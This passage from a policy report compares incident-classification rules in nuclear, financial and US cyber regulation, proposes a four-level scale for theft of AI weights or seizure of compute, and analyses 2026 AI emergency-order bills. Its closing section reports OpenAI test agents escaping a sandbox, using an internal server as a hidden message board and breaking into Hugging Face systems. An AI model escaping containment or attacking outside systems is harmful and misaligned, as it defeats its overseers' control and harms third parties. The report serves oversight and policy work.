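| 2:05 | The shift manager finds the matching action level and declares an alert | 2:18, which is 15 minutes after the control room had the information |
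| 2:12 | The plant telephones the NRC | 2:15, which is 15 minutes after the defence plan started |
| 2:17 | The plant notifies state and local agencies | 2:20, which is 15 minutes after the declaration |
| 2:25 | The intruders get through the inner fence, and the shift manager declares a site area emergency | 15 minutes after the control room learns of it |

Under the eCFR's *Notification of physical security events*, a nuclear plant makes a short call to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), giving its name, the type of attack, and whether the attack is imminent, in progress or over. The plant may call the police first, and it does not have to identify the attackers or their employer.

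The weak point is the call at 2:03. The 15-minute limit for classification starts only when the control room has the information, so a supervisor could take half an hour to call and delay every later step without breaking the limit. In comments on a draft of the industry guidance, the NRC asked for a note on the importance of timely and accurate communication between security supervisors and the control room. An AI developer could have the same problem if its network monitors report to one executive and another decides what to tell the government.

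### Theft of nuclear material and loss of secrets

Plants once had an hour to report any physical security event. In 2023, the NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023) replaced that single deadline with several, according to how serious the event is. The rules for facilities now work as follows:

- 15 minutes after starting a security response to an actual or imminent attack
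- 1 hour after discovering an event that gives "reason to believe" someone has stolen nuclear material, tried to steal it or threatened to
- 4 hours after discovering that an unauthorised person has entered a protected area or tried to, or that a previously unknown weakness could defeat the plant's defences
- 8 hours after discovering certain uncorrected security failures that could have let someone in

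Attempts and weaknesses therefore count, but a weakness gets a longer deadline than a theft. The AI bills mostly classify these events as either reportable or not. With several deadlines, lawmakers could include near misses without requiring companies to deal with them as fast as a completed theft.

A leaked classified document is a closer comparison for stolen weights than stolen uranium is, because documents and weights can be copied without removing the original. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed that companies report any actual or suspected loss or compromise of classified information within an hour of discovering it, and follow up in writing within 48 hours. A company that later concluded nothing had leaked would have to explain that conclusion in writing within 48 hours of reaching it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive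 Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

The same proposal would abolish a separate set of cyber-attack notices for nuclear plants. No plant has ever submitted one, because plants have reported such incidents through ordinary safety and security channels. Lawmakers should check for a similar overlap before they create a new reporting office for AI, since a security team in a crisis will probably contact an office it already knows.

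### Numerical thresholds in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. They must report "major" computer incidents to their regulators, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) defines which incidents are major. The incident must first affect critical services. In most cases it must also pass at least two of these thresholds:

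| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Clients and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients, more than 100,000 clients, more than 30% of the financial companies it deals with, or more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
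| Duration | The incident lasts more than 24 hours, or a critical service is down for more than 2 hours |
| Geography | An impact in at least two EU countries |
| Data | A loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality that harms the company's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | More than €100,000, or likely to exceed it |

A company must estimate the number of clients or the cost if it does not know the exact figure. Repeated small incidents count as one major incident if they have the same apparent cause, happen at least twice in six months and together meet the test for a major incident. A similar rule would help classify the theft of a model in pieces.

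Malicious, unauthorised access to the company's systems that "may result in data losses" is enough on its own to make an incident major, even if nobody has shown that any data left. The Commission reasons that an intrusion can have serious consequences even if its effects are not immediately known. SB 53's harm qualifier for model weights takes nearly the opposite approach.

DORA does not apply to AI developers as such, but its criteria can be tested on Larkfield. The engineer had a valid login, so a lawyer could argue that her access was authorised. By noon on Thursday, however, the incident had lasted 37 hours and the loss of confidentiality had plainly harmed the business. Those facts meet two thresholds, so the incident would be major if the storage system supported a critical function.

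A companion regulation from 2025 sets the deadlines. A company must send its first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident. The 24-hour limit is meant to stop companies from gaining time by delaying the classification. But if a company first classifies an incident as major after the 24 hours have passed, it gets four hours from that decision. A regulator would then have to examine whether the company could reasonably have decided sooner.

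Many respondents to the public consultation on the draft found the classification too complex and the reporting process difficult to manage during an incident. Banks at least have experience counting affected clients and lost transactions, but most of the criteria would show nothing after a quiet theft of model weights.

### The US scale for cyber incidents

The US government uses a severity scale for cyber incidents to coordinate its agencies. President Obama set out the system in July 2016 in the *Presidential Policy Directive* known as PPD-41, and a White House fact sheet introduced the scale as a common framework. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White House Issues Directive on Cyber Attacks* describes a six-level rating based on impact.

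Level 0 is for unsubstantiated or inconsequential events. An incident reaches level 3 if it is likely to have a "demonstrable" impact on matters such as public safety, national security or the economy, and level 4 if the likely impact is "significant". Level 5 is for an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives. Federal agencies, not the victim, assign the level. CISA, the federal cyber-security agency, scores incidents from 0 to 100 using answers to questions such as what information is affected and how hard recovery will be. Each score corresponds to a level.

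The level determines how much of the government gets involved. According to Hunton's *White House Releases New Policy on Federal Cyber Incident Response*, the government normally only stays aware of how a private company is responding. From level 3 upwards, an incident counts as significant, and agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group that may include private companies. In that group, the Justice Department leads the investigation, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim protect its systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence provides intelligence. A separate Cyber Response Group coordinates policy. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* places it under the president's cybersecurity coordinator.

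This can happen within days. On 13 December 2020, news broke that intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which many government agencies used. Three days later, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a coordination group. By then, customers had been installing the infected updates for about nine months.

The scale is a poor template for classifying a theft of weights in the first hours, because its levels depend on likely impact. One analyst might put the Larkfield theft at level 2 because no harm has followed yet, and another at level 4 because the model could help with cyber attacks. The directive also sets no time limit for choosing a level. The scale is better suited to a later decision, when officials have intelligence about the thief and need to know which departments to involve. A high level does not itself allow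 anyone to shut down a data centre, which requires a separate emergency power.

### Conditions for a fast decision

The nuclear and financial rules can have short deadlines because they depend on what has already happened, such as a pressure reading, a breached fence or a two-hour service outage. The US cyber scale depends on a forecast and has no deadline. An AI trigger that asked a security team whether a theft "materially increased catastrophic risk" would also require a forecast, so it would be hard to combine with a short deadline.

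The person who sees the evidence must have the authority to act on it. A nuclear shift manager can declare an emergency without calling the chief executive. Plants must also show, through a detailed staffing analysis, that people with emergency duties on a shift have no other tasks that would keep them from performing those duties in time. Many companies, however, would expect a security engineer to consult a manager, who would consult a lawyer, who would want to speak to the board. An hour is not enough for that late at night. A law with a short deadline should therefore require the developer to name a duty officer for every shift and protect that officer from dismissal for a mistaken report made in good faith.

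Mistakes are certain at this speed, so the rules need a way to correct them. Nuclear plants can retract a security report by telephone if they explain why, and they must call again if they learn something significant. The industry's guidance also covers retracting the notice of an emergency declaration, and NEI (2024) revised that section after experience at plants. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false ballistic missile warning to the whole state. The agency had not prepared a way to correct a false alert, and it took 38 minutes to send a correction.

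Agreeing on the classes beforehand matters as much for the people who receive a report as for the sender. US nuclear plants hold a large exercise with state and local authorities every two years, which teaches officials what they would do at each class. A federal agency that first saw the term "checkpoint" in a report that one had been stolen would lose hours asking what it meant. Larkfield and the agency could rehearse a theft with a decoy file and measure how long each call took.

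These rules are still changing. In July 2026, the NRC proposed letting all types of reactor use a more flexible, performance-based form of emergency planning. Regulators with decades of practice with fixed procedures have some idea of what they lose by relaxing them. AI regulators lack that experience, which is a reason to start with a few simple thresholds and revise them after each exercise.

### Where the comparison fails

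A nuclear plant can discover a theft by counting its stock. If its records list 40 containers of uranium and the store holds 39, something is wrong, even if every camera failed. Counting files would not reveal the theft of Larkfield's weights, because copying them leaves the originals in place. Larkfield's only evidence is in logs and network records, which an intruder may be able to delete. The closest substitute for an inventory is a separate log that the intruder cannot reach.

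Nuclear rules also grade a theft by quantity. Two kilograms of plutonium is enough to put a theft in the most serious of three categories. Quantity is a poor measure for model weights, because a thief can compress them. It would be better to grade each model by what it can do before any theft, so that the duty officer only has to look up the missing model's grade.

The developer holds most of the indicators, as a nuclear operator does, but the NRC stations its own inspectors at operating plants, and a plant that declares an alert or worse sends the agency live data from its systems. No US agency has a comparable view of a frontier developer's storage. The government could ask for a continuous feed of access logs, but the feed would reveal the company's research schedule and become a target for spies. A narrower version would send the government only the time and type of each serious alarm.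 Officials could then ask about any unexplained alarm, and a chief executive who was taking the weights himself would find it harder to hide this from them.

Fast classification is less useful after a theft of weights than during a nuclear accident. Officials who learn that a reactor is damaged can evacuate people before a release reaches them. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, however, could copy a terabyte of weights within the 15 minutes a nuclear plant has to classify an emergency. Speed is more useful for stopping a slow transfer, responding to the takeover of a compute cluster, or warning other developers.

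### Severity scales proposed for AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined a widely used set of terms in its 2024 paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. An "AI incident" has caused harm, a "serious AI incident" has caused death or comparably grave harm, and an "AI disaster" disrupts a community or society to a degree that may exceed its ability to cope. Events that could plausibly lead to harm are "hazards", which can also be serious. The theft of a model could therefore be a serious hazard before anyone is hurt. This means the OECD's scale covers a theft that SB 53 leaves out, though someone still has to judge what the thief could plausibly do.

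Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed three levels of loss of control in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025): "deviation", "bounded loss of control" and "strict loss of control". The levels depend on how severe the outcome is and how long it lasts. Duration is useful for classifying seizures because it distinguishes a brief takeover of a cluster from the permanent loss of a weights file. But nobody can know in the first hour how long a loss of control will last, so a drafter would have to use something observable instead, such as whether the operator has tried and failed to cancel the taker's access.

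A 2025 RAND report on emergency planning for loss of control covers detecting an incident, escalating it to the right people and containing it. A severity scale mainly helps with escalation, because it specifies whom a duty officer should call and how soon. It cannot make up for missing alarms or an agency without the power to act.

### An illustration with four levels

The table below applies the methods above to seizures of weights or compute. It is this report's own illustration and does not come from any statute or published proposal. "Listed weights" are those of frontier models that the developer has registered with the agency in advance, including checkpoints and compressed copies. "Approvers" are the people registered to approve a transfer or a large computing job. For levels 1 to 3, the time limit covers both classifying the event and telephoning the agency.

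| Level | Indicator | Decision-maker | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exposure | Someone without permission held a login or badge that could have copied listed weights or controlled the cluster, but logs show no copying or use | Developer's duty officer | 24 hours from discovery |
| 2. Suspected seizure | Listed weights have moved towards a device the company does not manage, or an unknown administrator or job has appeared on the cluster, and no approver has confirmed it within an hour | Developer's duty officer | 2 hours from the alarm |
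| 3. Confirmed seizure | The approvers deny permitting the event, and logs show a copy outside the company or an outsider using the cluster | Developer's duty officer, or the agency's if outside evidence reaches it first | 15 minutes from having both facts |
| 4. Critical seizure | A level 3 event involves a model on the agency's list of the most dangerous, or the operator cannot remove the taker from a cluster of at least 10,000 chips | Agency's duty officer | 1 hour from the level 3 call |

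In Larkfield's case, the alarm comes at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If no approver has confirmed the transfer by 10 a.m., Larkfield must report a suspected seizure by 11 a.m. At noon the last approver denies permitting the transfer and the logs show a copy abroad, so the level 3 call is due by 12:15 p.m. If the model is on the agency's list, the agency must declare level 4 by 1:15 p.m. That deadline is almost a day before the report would be due under Larkfield's statute, but 38 hours after the copying began, because nobody noticed the copying for the first 34 hours.

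The case of the intruder who used 500 of Larkfield's chips at night would reach level 3 once the approvers denied knowing her. It would reach level 4 only if she had locked out the administrators, or if the model she had stolen from another company was on the agency's list. A duty officer could check either fact without guessing what she planned to do.

Ten developers would make about 17 level 2 calls a year over suspicious transfers, given the error rates assumed earlier for good monitoring software and a telephone check. Level 1 has the longest time limit because it could produce many more calls, since people often lose passwords. The numbers in the table are guesses that exercises would have to test, especially the 10,000-chip figure, because a stolen model can do serious damage running on far fewer chips.

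The scale works worst if the person who seizes the compute or weights runs the company, because the duty officer reports to that person. The agency would need to accept calls from any registered approver and classify an event on the approver's evidence alone. Level 4 also requires the agency to have assessed each model before it is taken. If the agency's list of assessed models is a year out of date, the newest and most capable model may not be on it.

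## Emergency orders: who decides, what follows and who reviews

On the four-level scale, the agency could declare Larkfield's loss a critical seizure by 1:15 p.m. on Thursday, but it could not switch anything off without the power to issue an emergency order. Two bills in the US House of Representatives and an amendment to the UK's cyber-security bill, all proposed in 2026, would create that power.

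| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), section 8 | Alex Sobel's amendment (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of State |
| What she must conclude | A covered incident has occurred | A developer's work on a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An AI system has helped cause a security or operational compromise that poses a catastrophic risk |
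| Who must obey | The company that offers the model | The developer and those acting with it | The data-centre operator |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None |
| First review | The Secretary, within 5 days of a petition | A hearing in the Commerce Department, with a decision within 30 days of the application | High Court, with no deadline |
| Report to legislators | Required, with no deadline | Within 3 days | Within 7 days |
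| Highest penalty | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison | A criminal offence, with no sentence stated |

None of the three makes the theft of weights by a person a sufficient ground for an order.

### The AI Kill Switch Act step by step

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the head of CISA. The U.S. Congress text dated 13 July, ten days before the bill was introduced, sets out a five-step procedure.

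1. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred. She orders the company to respond in proportion to the incident's "nature and immediacy". She may tell it to stop the model from producing answers, cut off particular users or all of them, or shut the system down.
2. As soon as practicable, the company preserves the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of how the system ran), notifies affected users where it can, and confirms that it has obeyed. CISA then verifies this by audit, inspection or other forensic means.
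3. Within 48 hours of the order, the company may petition the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force in the meantime.
4. The Secretary has five days to answer the petition. If she does not answer, the bill treats her silence as a refusal.
5. Within 60 days of the order, the company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review it.

If the Secretary issued an order at noon on a Thursday, the company would have until noon on Saturday to petition, and she would have to reply by the following Thursday. The company could go to court without waiting for her reply. But the bill does not require her to give the company written reasons, and it has no rule on when she must lift the order.

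The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to prepare milder measures in advance, such as slowing a model's output, reducing its computing power, disabling a single capability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. Moving customers matters most where a hospital or a power company depends on the model, because a sudden shutdown could endanger people.

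A company that defied an emergency order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Other breaches would carry penalties of up to $2 million a day. The $20 million penalty exceeds the daily revenue of any company that earns less than about $7.3 billion a year from its model. A company that earned $20 billion a year would lose about $55 million in sales for each day offline, so it might find it cheaper to pay the penalty than to obey. The Secretary could refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an injunction, which few companies would defy.

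Coverage under the bill depends on spending and revenue as well as on the model. Training the model must have taken more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices. The company must also offer it to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would therefore exclude almost any thief, as well as a laboratory that had trained a very capable model but not yet sold it.

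### Whether human theft is on the list

The Kill Switch Act's four categories of covered incident do not include an engineer copying a model's weights. The categories are interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, unintended conduct by the system that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage, concealment by the system from its monitors, and loss of control.

A seizure by a person could still come within the first two categories, because the clause on interference does not specify who must interfere. Its wording would cover an intruder who took over Larkfield's cluster and blocked the company's command to shut down the model, although the drafters probably had a disobedient model in mind. On that reading, the bill would cover some hostile takeovers of compute, provided that the operator had tried and failed to switch off a covered system.

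The other possibility arises much later, if a buyer runs the stolen model and its conduct kills ten people. A lawyer could then argue that Larkfield, the developer, had not intended that conduct. But the Secretary's order would go to Larkfield, so it would shut down the copy that Larkfield's customers use and leave the buyer's copy running.

The bill's 15-day reporting deadline is also poorly suited to an emergency power, because a Secretary who wanted to act in the first week might have to learn of the incident from intelligence, the press or a victim.

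### The FRONTIER Act in days

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce issue provisional and final emergency orders. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary may issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" that a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem and to be heard. If the danger is too close to allow this, the Secretary may skip these steps, but must explain why in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and promptly afterwards offer the developer a chance to fix the problem.

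| Day | Latest point for each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | She sends Congress a copy and her preliminary reasons |
| 10 | The developer applies for an expedited hearing |
| 40 | The Secretary decides the application, if it arrived on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

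A developer that applied on the first day would get a decision by day 31. The provisional order would then lapse within another seven days unless the Secretary issued a final one. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the information she relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The hearing officer may be someone she has chosen.

A final order requires a full written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for testing such risks, she must apply them and attach the result. She can renew the order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that date. She cannot replace an expired provisional order with another on the same facts.

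Every order must include a timetable for compliance and the conditions for lifting it. The Secretary must rescind an order once those conditions are met or the developer's work no longer presents the danger. If a developer asks her to rescind an order, she has 14 days to answer. An order may apply only to certain users, purposes or routes of access, or only for as long as a specified security measure is missing.

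The bill restricts the courts much more than it restricts the Secretary. Until she issues a final order, no court may review or suspend the provisional one unless the challenger claims that the law or her authority under it is unconstitutional. After that, only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., may hear a challenge. It must set a schedule within ten days of the filing, and it may overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Filing a challenge does not suspend the order.

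A provisional order could keep a model offline for 45 days and then lapse with no final order. Read literally, the bill would not let any court decide whether that order had complied with the statute, because statutory review begins only with a final order. Applying for a hearing may also delay a developer's access to judicial review, because the Secretary must decide the application before issuing a final order. If the developer does not apply, the Secretary can issue a final order from day 11, which the developer can challenge immediately.

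### Why a theft triggers a report and not an order

Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would have 72 hours to report the copying of its weights, even if no one had been hurt. An emergency order requires a catastrophic risk that is "imminent", meaning present or impending. To count as catastrophic, the risk must involve harm above the Act's thresholds (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage), and the model must do one of three things: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime; or evade control.

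Larkfield's stolen model might be capable of all that, but the Secretary can issue an order only over danger from the developer's own development, deployment or internal use. After the theft, the danger comes from what the engineer or her buyer does with the copy, and suspending Larkfield's work would not reduce it. The rule on rescission leads to the same result, because the Secretary must lift an order if the developer's work would present no imminent catastrophic risk without it. The stolen copy is equally dangerous whether or not Larkfield's service is running.

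The definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, which could cover weights on a badly protected server, but the power to issue orders omits storage. A Secretary who learned that intruders were still inside Larkfield's network therefore could not order Larkfield to move the weights. She could suspend Larkfield's internal use of the model until it had installed particular security measures, if she found that this use presented a catastrophic risk. Adding "storage" to the order power would let her deal with the danger directly, before anyone copied the weights.

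A theft could also lead to an order by a longer route. The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a licensed outside assessor. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary for AI Security could demand a special assessment. An assessor who concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The bill sets no deadline for the special assessment or for the Secretary's response, so the timing of this route is too uncertain for an attack in progress.

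The order power suits a seizure by the company's own leaders better, because their use of the model is the developer's internal use. The Secretary would still have to find one of the three kinds of catastrophe. A chief executive who secretly ran the model for a political campaign would probably cause none of them, even if the abuse were serious.

### The British proposals

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment with supporters from several parties. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the campaign group's work with him on it. Sobel told The Telegraph that "the gap between these threats and our preparedness is untenable", and compared the potential harm from an uncontrolled superintelligent system to that of a nuclear strike.

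UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let ministers write regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems there. The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- someone or something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer system
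- the use of an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this, whether or not the AI acted by itself
- the compromise is reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

An ordinary theft of weights would not meet the second condition, because an engineer can copy a file without an AI system, but a theft by someone using a public AI model as a hacking tool might. A more important limit for seizures is that the definition covers only AI systems that a data centre makes available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A gang that ran a stolen model for its own use in a data centre outside London would not make it available to anyone else, so the power would not apply to that model.

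The Secretary of State would have to explain a direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in both Houses. If an operator disobeyed, or seemed about to, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems. They would then have to give the operator written reasons and tell it about its right to go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation.

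That right applies only if the officials have used their enforcement powers. An operator that obeyed the first direction at once would have no express claim to compensation under the clause, though it could seek ordinary judicial review. An operator that cooperates should have at least as good a remedy as one that resists.

The Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June 2026 and passed the bill on 16 June. Lord Clement-Jones later tabled an amendment on the same subject in the Lords. The government's bill had from the start given the Secretary of State a more general power to direct regulated organisations to take specific steps against a cyber threat to national security. That power does not mention AI, but it might apply to a British data centre that hosted a stolen model.

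### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Neither American bill was law at the start of December. On 26 November Broadband Breakfast reported that Representative Lieu wanted H.R. 9917 to pass before the current Congress ended on 3 January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it to try again.

H.R. 9925 went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee vote in September and wanted to add language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September, the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end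 of November, the bill's sponsors were still rewriting it (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Lieu will join the House leadership in January. That improves the prospects for his bill. Lau and colleagues also noted that some incoming committee leaders opposed a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own jurisdictions. One bill gives the power to Homeland Security and the other to Commerce, so a contest between committees could affect which Secretary receives it.

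The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would conflict if Congress passed both as written. Under the FRONTIER Act's exclusive-means rule, no other law could authorise a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. A developer that received an order from Homeland Security could therefore argue that it was unenforceable, and a court might spend the first days of an emergency deciding which statute applied.

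### When the thief has the copy

The American orders bind companies that the government already knows, and not whoever runs the server abroad that holds the engineer's copy.

The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses that copy. Its orders cover any model made by modifying the original weights, including by compressing them, and later models trained largely on the original's answers. But they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert" with them. A thief acts against the developer, as does the thief's cloud provider if it is involved at all. An order would therefore cover the stolen copy without binding anyone who could switch it off.

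What can reach the copy depends on where it runs.

| Location of the copy | Who could stop it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips at an American cloud company | The company itself, or a US judge | Someone must first find the account |
| Rented chips at a foreign company | That company, or its own country's police and courts | Formal requests between countries are slow |
| The thief's own machines | Local police | The government there may be protecting the thief |

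Larkfield's fastest option is to call the cloud provider, send its evidence and ask the provider to suspend the customer the same day. Cloud contracts normally allow the provider to suspend a customer who breaks the law, but the provider may hesitate, since it cannot easily look inside a customer's program and could face a claim if Larkfield is wrong. A judge can issue a search warrant for the server if the FBI shows probable cause. Federal law also lets investigators require a provider to preserve its records for 90 days without a court order, but this does not stop the customer from using the model.

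Microsoft's campaign against Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, shows that court orders against hosts can work quickly. In October 2020 the company obtained a federal order to disable the servers that controlled the network. By 18 October, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, including most of the replacements the criminals had added. The group was operating again within months. Stolen weights would be harder to suppress, because a single surviving server could run the whole model and a copy on an offline drive could restore it.

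The police depend on their foreign counterparts when they need help abroad. A presidential review group estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for electronic evidence. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime gives its members 24-hour contact points and a quick way to ask each other to preserve data.

A drafter could close part of this gap with a separate order for any company that supplies computing or storage to a stolen copy. Once an official served the order, the company would have to suspend the named account and keep an image of its disks. The order should identify the account or server and not rely on a digital fingerprint of the weights, because compressing the model changes the fingerprint. A judge should confirm the order within a few days. In federal court, most restraining orders issued without notice already expire within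 14 days unless the court extends them.

A mistaken host order would also do less damage than a mistaken shutdown, because it would suspend one account, while shutting down Larkfield's service would affect every customer. An official could therefore issue a host order on weaker evidence than a shutdown requires. But the order would reach only hosts within the country's jurisdiction, and the thief may have deliberately chosen one outside it.

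### Speed against error

The case for emergency power is strongest when someone has taken over compute, because an order can still end the takeover. A lawsuit could take weeks, but an official with clear legal authority could call the data centre the same night.

Supporters can also point to deterrence, since a developer that expects a shutdown after a serious failure has a financial reason to prevent that failure. The threat of a shutdown does little to deter thieves, however, because they lose nothing when Larkfield's customers are cut off.

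Preparing for an emergency order may matter more than the order itself, because an unprepared operator might spend hours working out how to carry it out. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model. Sobel's clause would add secure communication channels, regular exercises and a review before a data centre could reopen. The channels would also be a target, because an attacker who learned to imitate the minister's instructions could shut down a data centre without breaking into it.

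The most immediate objection is that an order might be mistaken. Under the earlier assumptions about monitoring, 44 of every 100 shutdowns based on one alarm and a telephone check would be wrong. If the company earned $10 billion a year from the model, a mistaken 45-day order would cost it about $1.2 billion in sales, and businesses that relied on the model would also lose money. Neither American bill provides compensation for these losses.

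Abuse is harder to measure, because a Secretary could win concessions from a favoured company's rival by threatening an order without issuing one. There would then be no order to review, and so no hearing. If imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial part of officials' reason for acting, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause at least prevents them from avoiding the Act's procedure by using other laws, such as the export controls they used in June 2026.

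The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors halt mining at once if it put the public in immediate danger. The Court relied partly on the law's specific standards for inspectors and its provision for prompt review, which included a decision within five days on a request for temporary relief. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it upheld a bank president's suspension without a prior hearing, although he might wait 90 days for a decision.

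By that measure, the FRONTIER Act's 40 days to a hearing decision look defensible. But a grand jury had already indicted the bank president, and the Court treated the indictment as independent evidence that the suspension was not arbitrary. A Secretary could issue a provisional order against Larkfield before anyone outside her department had examined the case. A referral from an outside assessor would provide some of that independence. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary answers a petition faster, within five days, but she reviews her own decision, based on what the company can write in 48 hours. The appeals court is the fuller safeguard, and the company can go to it immediately.

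### What expiry, reasons and later review can repair

If officials do nothing, an order under the Kill Switch Act stays in force indefinitely, while one under the FRONTIER Act expires after 45 days at most. An expiry date better protects against an order that continues after the reason for it has gone because nobody wants to take responsibility for lifting it. The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is stricter still. Emergency regulations under it lapse after 30 days, or within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them.

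An expiry date gives less protection to a company that loses its customers in the first week of an order. A shorter first period would help, perhaps seven days for an order issued without notice, extendable only with a judge's approval. The official could still act immediately, and would have a week to assemble evidence she should be collecting anyway.

Written reasons make it harder to change the justification later and give a court something to test, but they take time to write. The FRONTIER Act sensibly accepts preliminary reasons for the first order and requires a full finding for the second. The Kill Switch Act could do the same and set a deadline for its report to Congress. In a theft, the reasons should explain how the order would affect the stolen copy, because an official who cannot explain this is probably about to shut down the wrong machine.

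Later review works only if a court can hear the case. Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to let the district court suspend a provisional order that lacked any reasonable basis, and rule on the legality of an order that had already lapsed. Letting the court suspend orders carries a risk, since a judge with little technical knowledge might allow a dangerous model to be restarted. Letting it rule on lapsed orders carries almost no risk, because the emergency is over by then. A ruling that the Secretary had acted unlawfully would not restore the lost sales, but it would bind her successors.

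## Testing the triggers against incidents that have happened

By the end of 2025, no developer had publicly confirmed a theft like Larkfield's, in which someone copies the complete weights of a closed frontier model. The incidents below, from 2023 to 2026, are partial matches at best. Some involved weights from smaller models, some control of computers that do not train frontier models, and others neither.

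### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model attacks a target program inside a sealed environment. In July 2026, two models got out of that environment. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran as agents and reached the internet through Artifactory, an internal server that supplied their software packages. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with a smaller part played by GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

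The agents found login details that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. They used these to get into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access at around this time |
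| 27 June | An alarm leads responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that an intruder has administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
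| 19 July | An alarm reveals a further compromise inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were probably responsible, and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

An outside investigation supports the main facts about the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The three researchers, from the testing organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the dates on which the company learned of events come from its own account.

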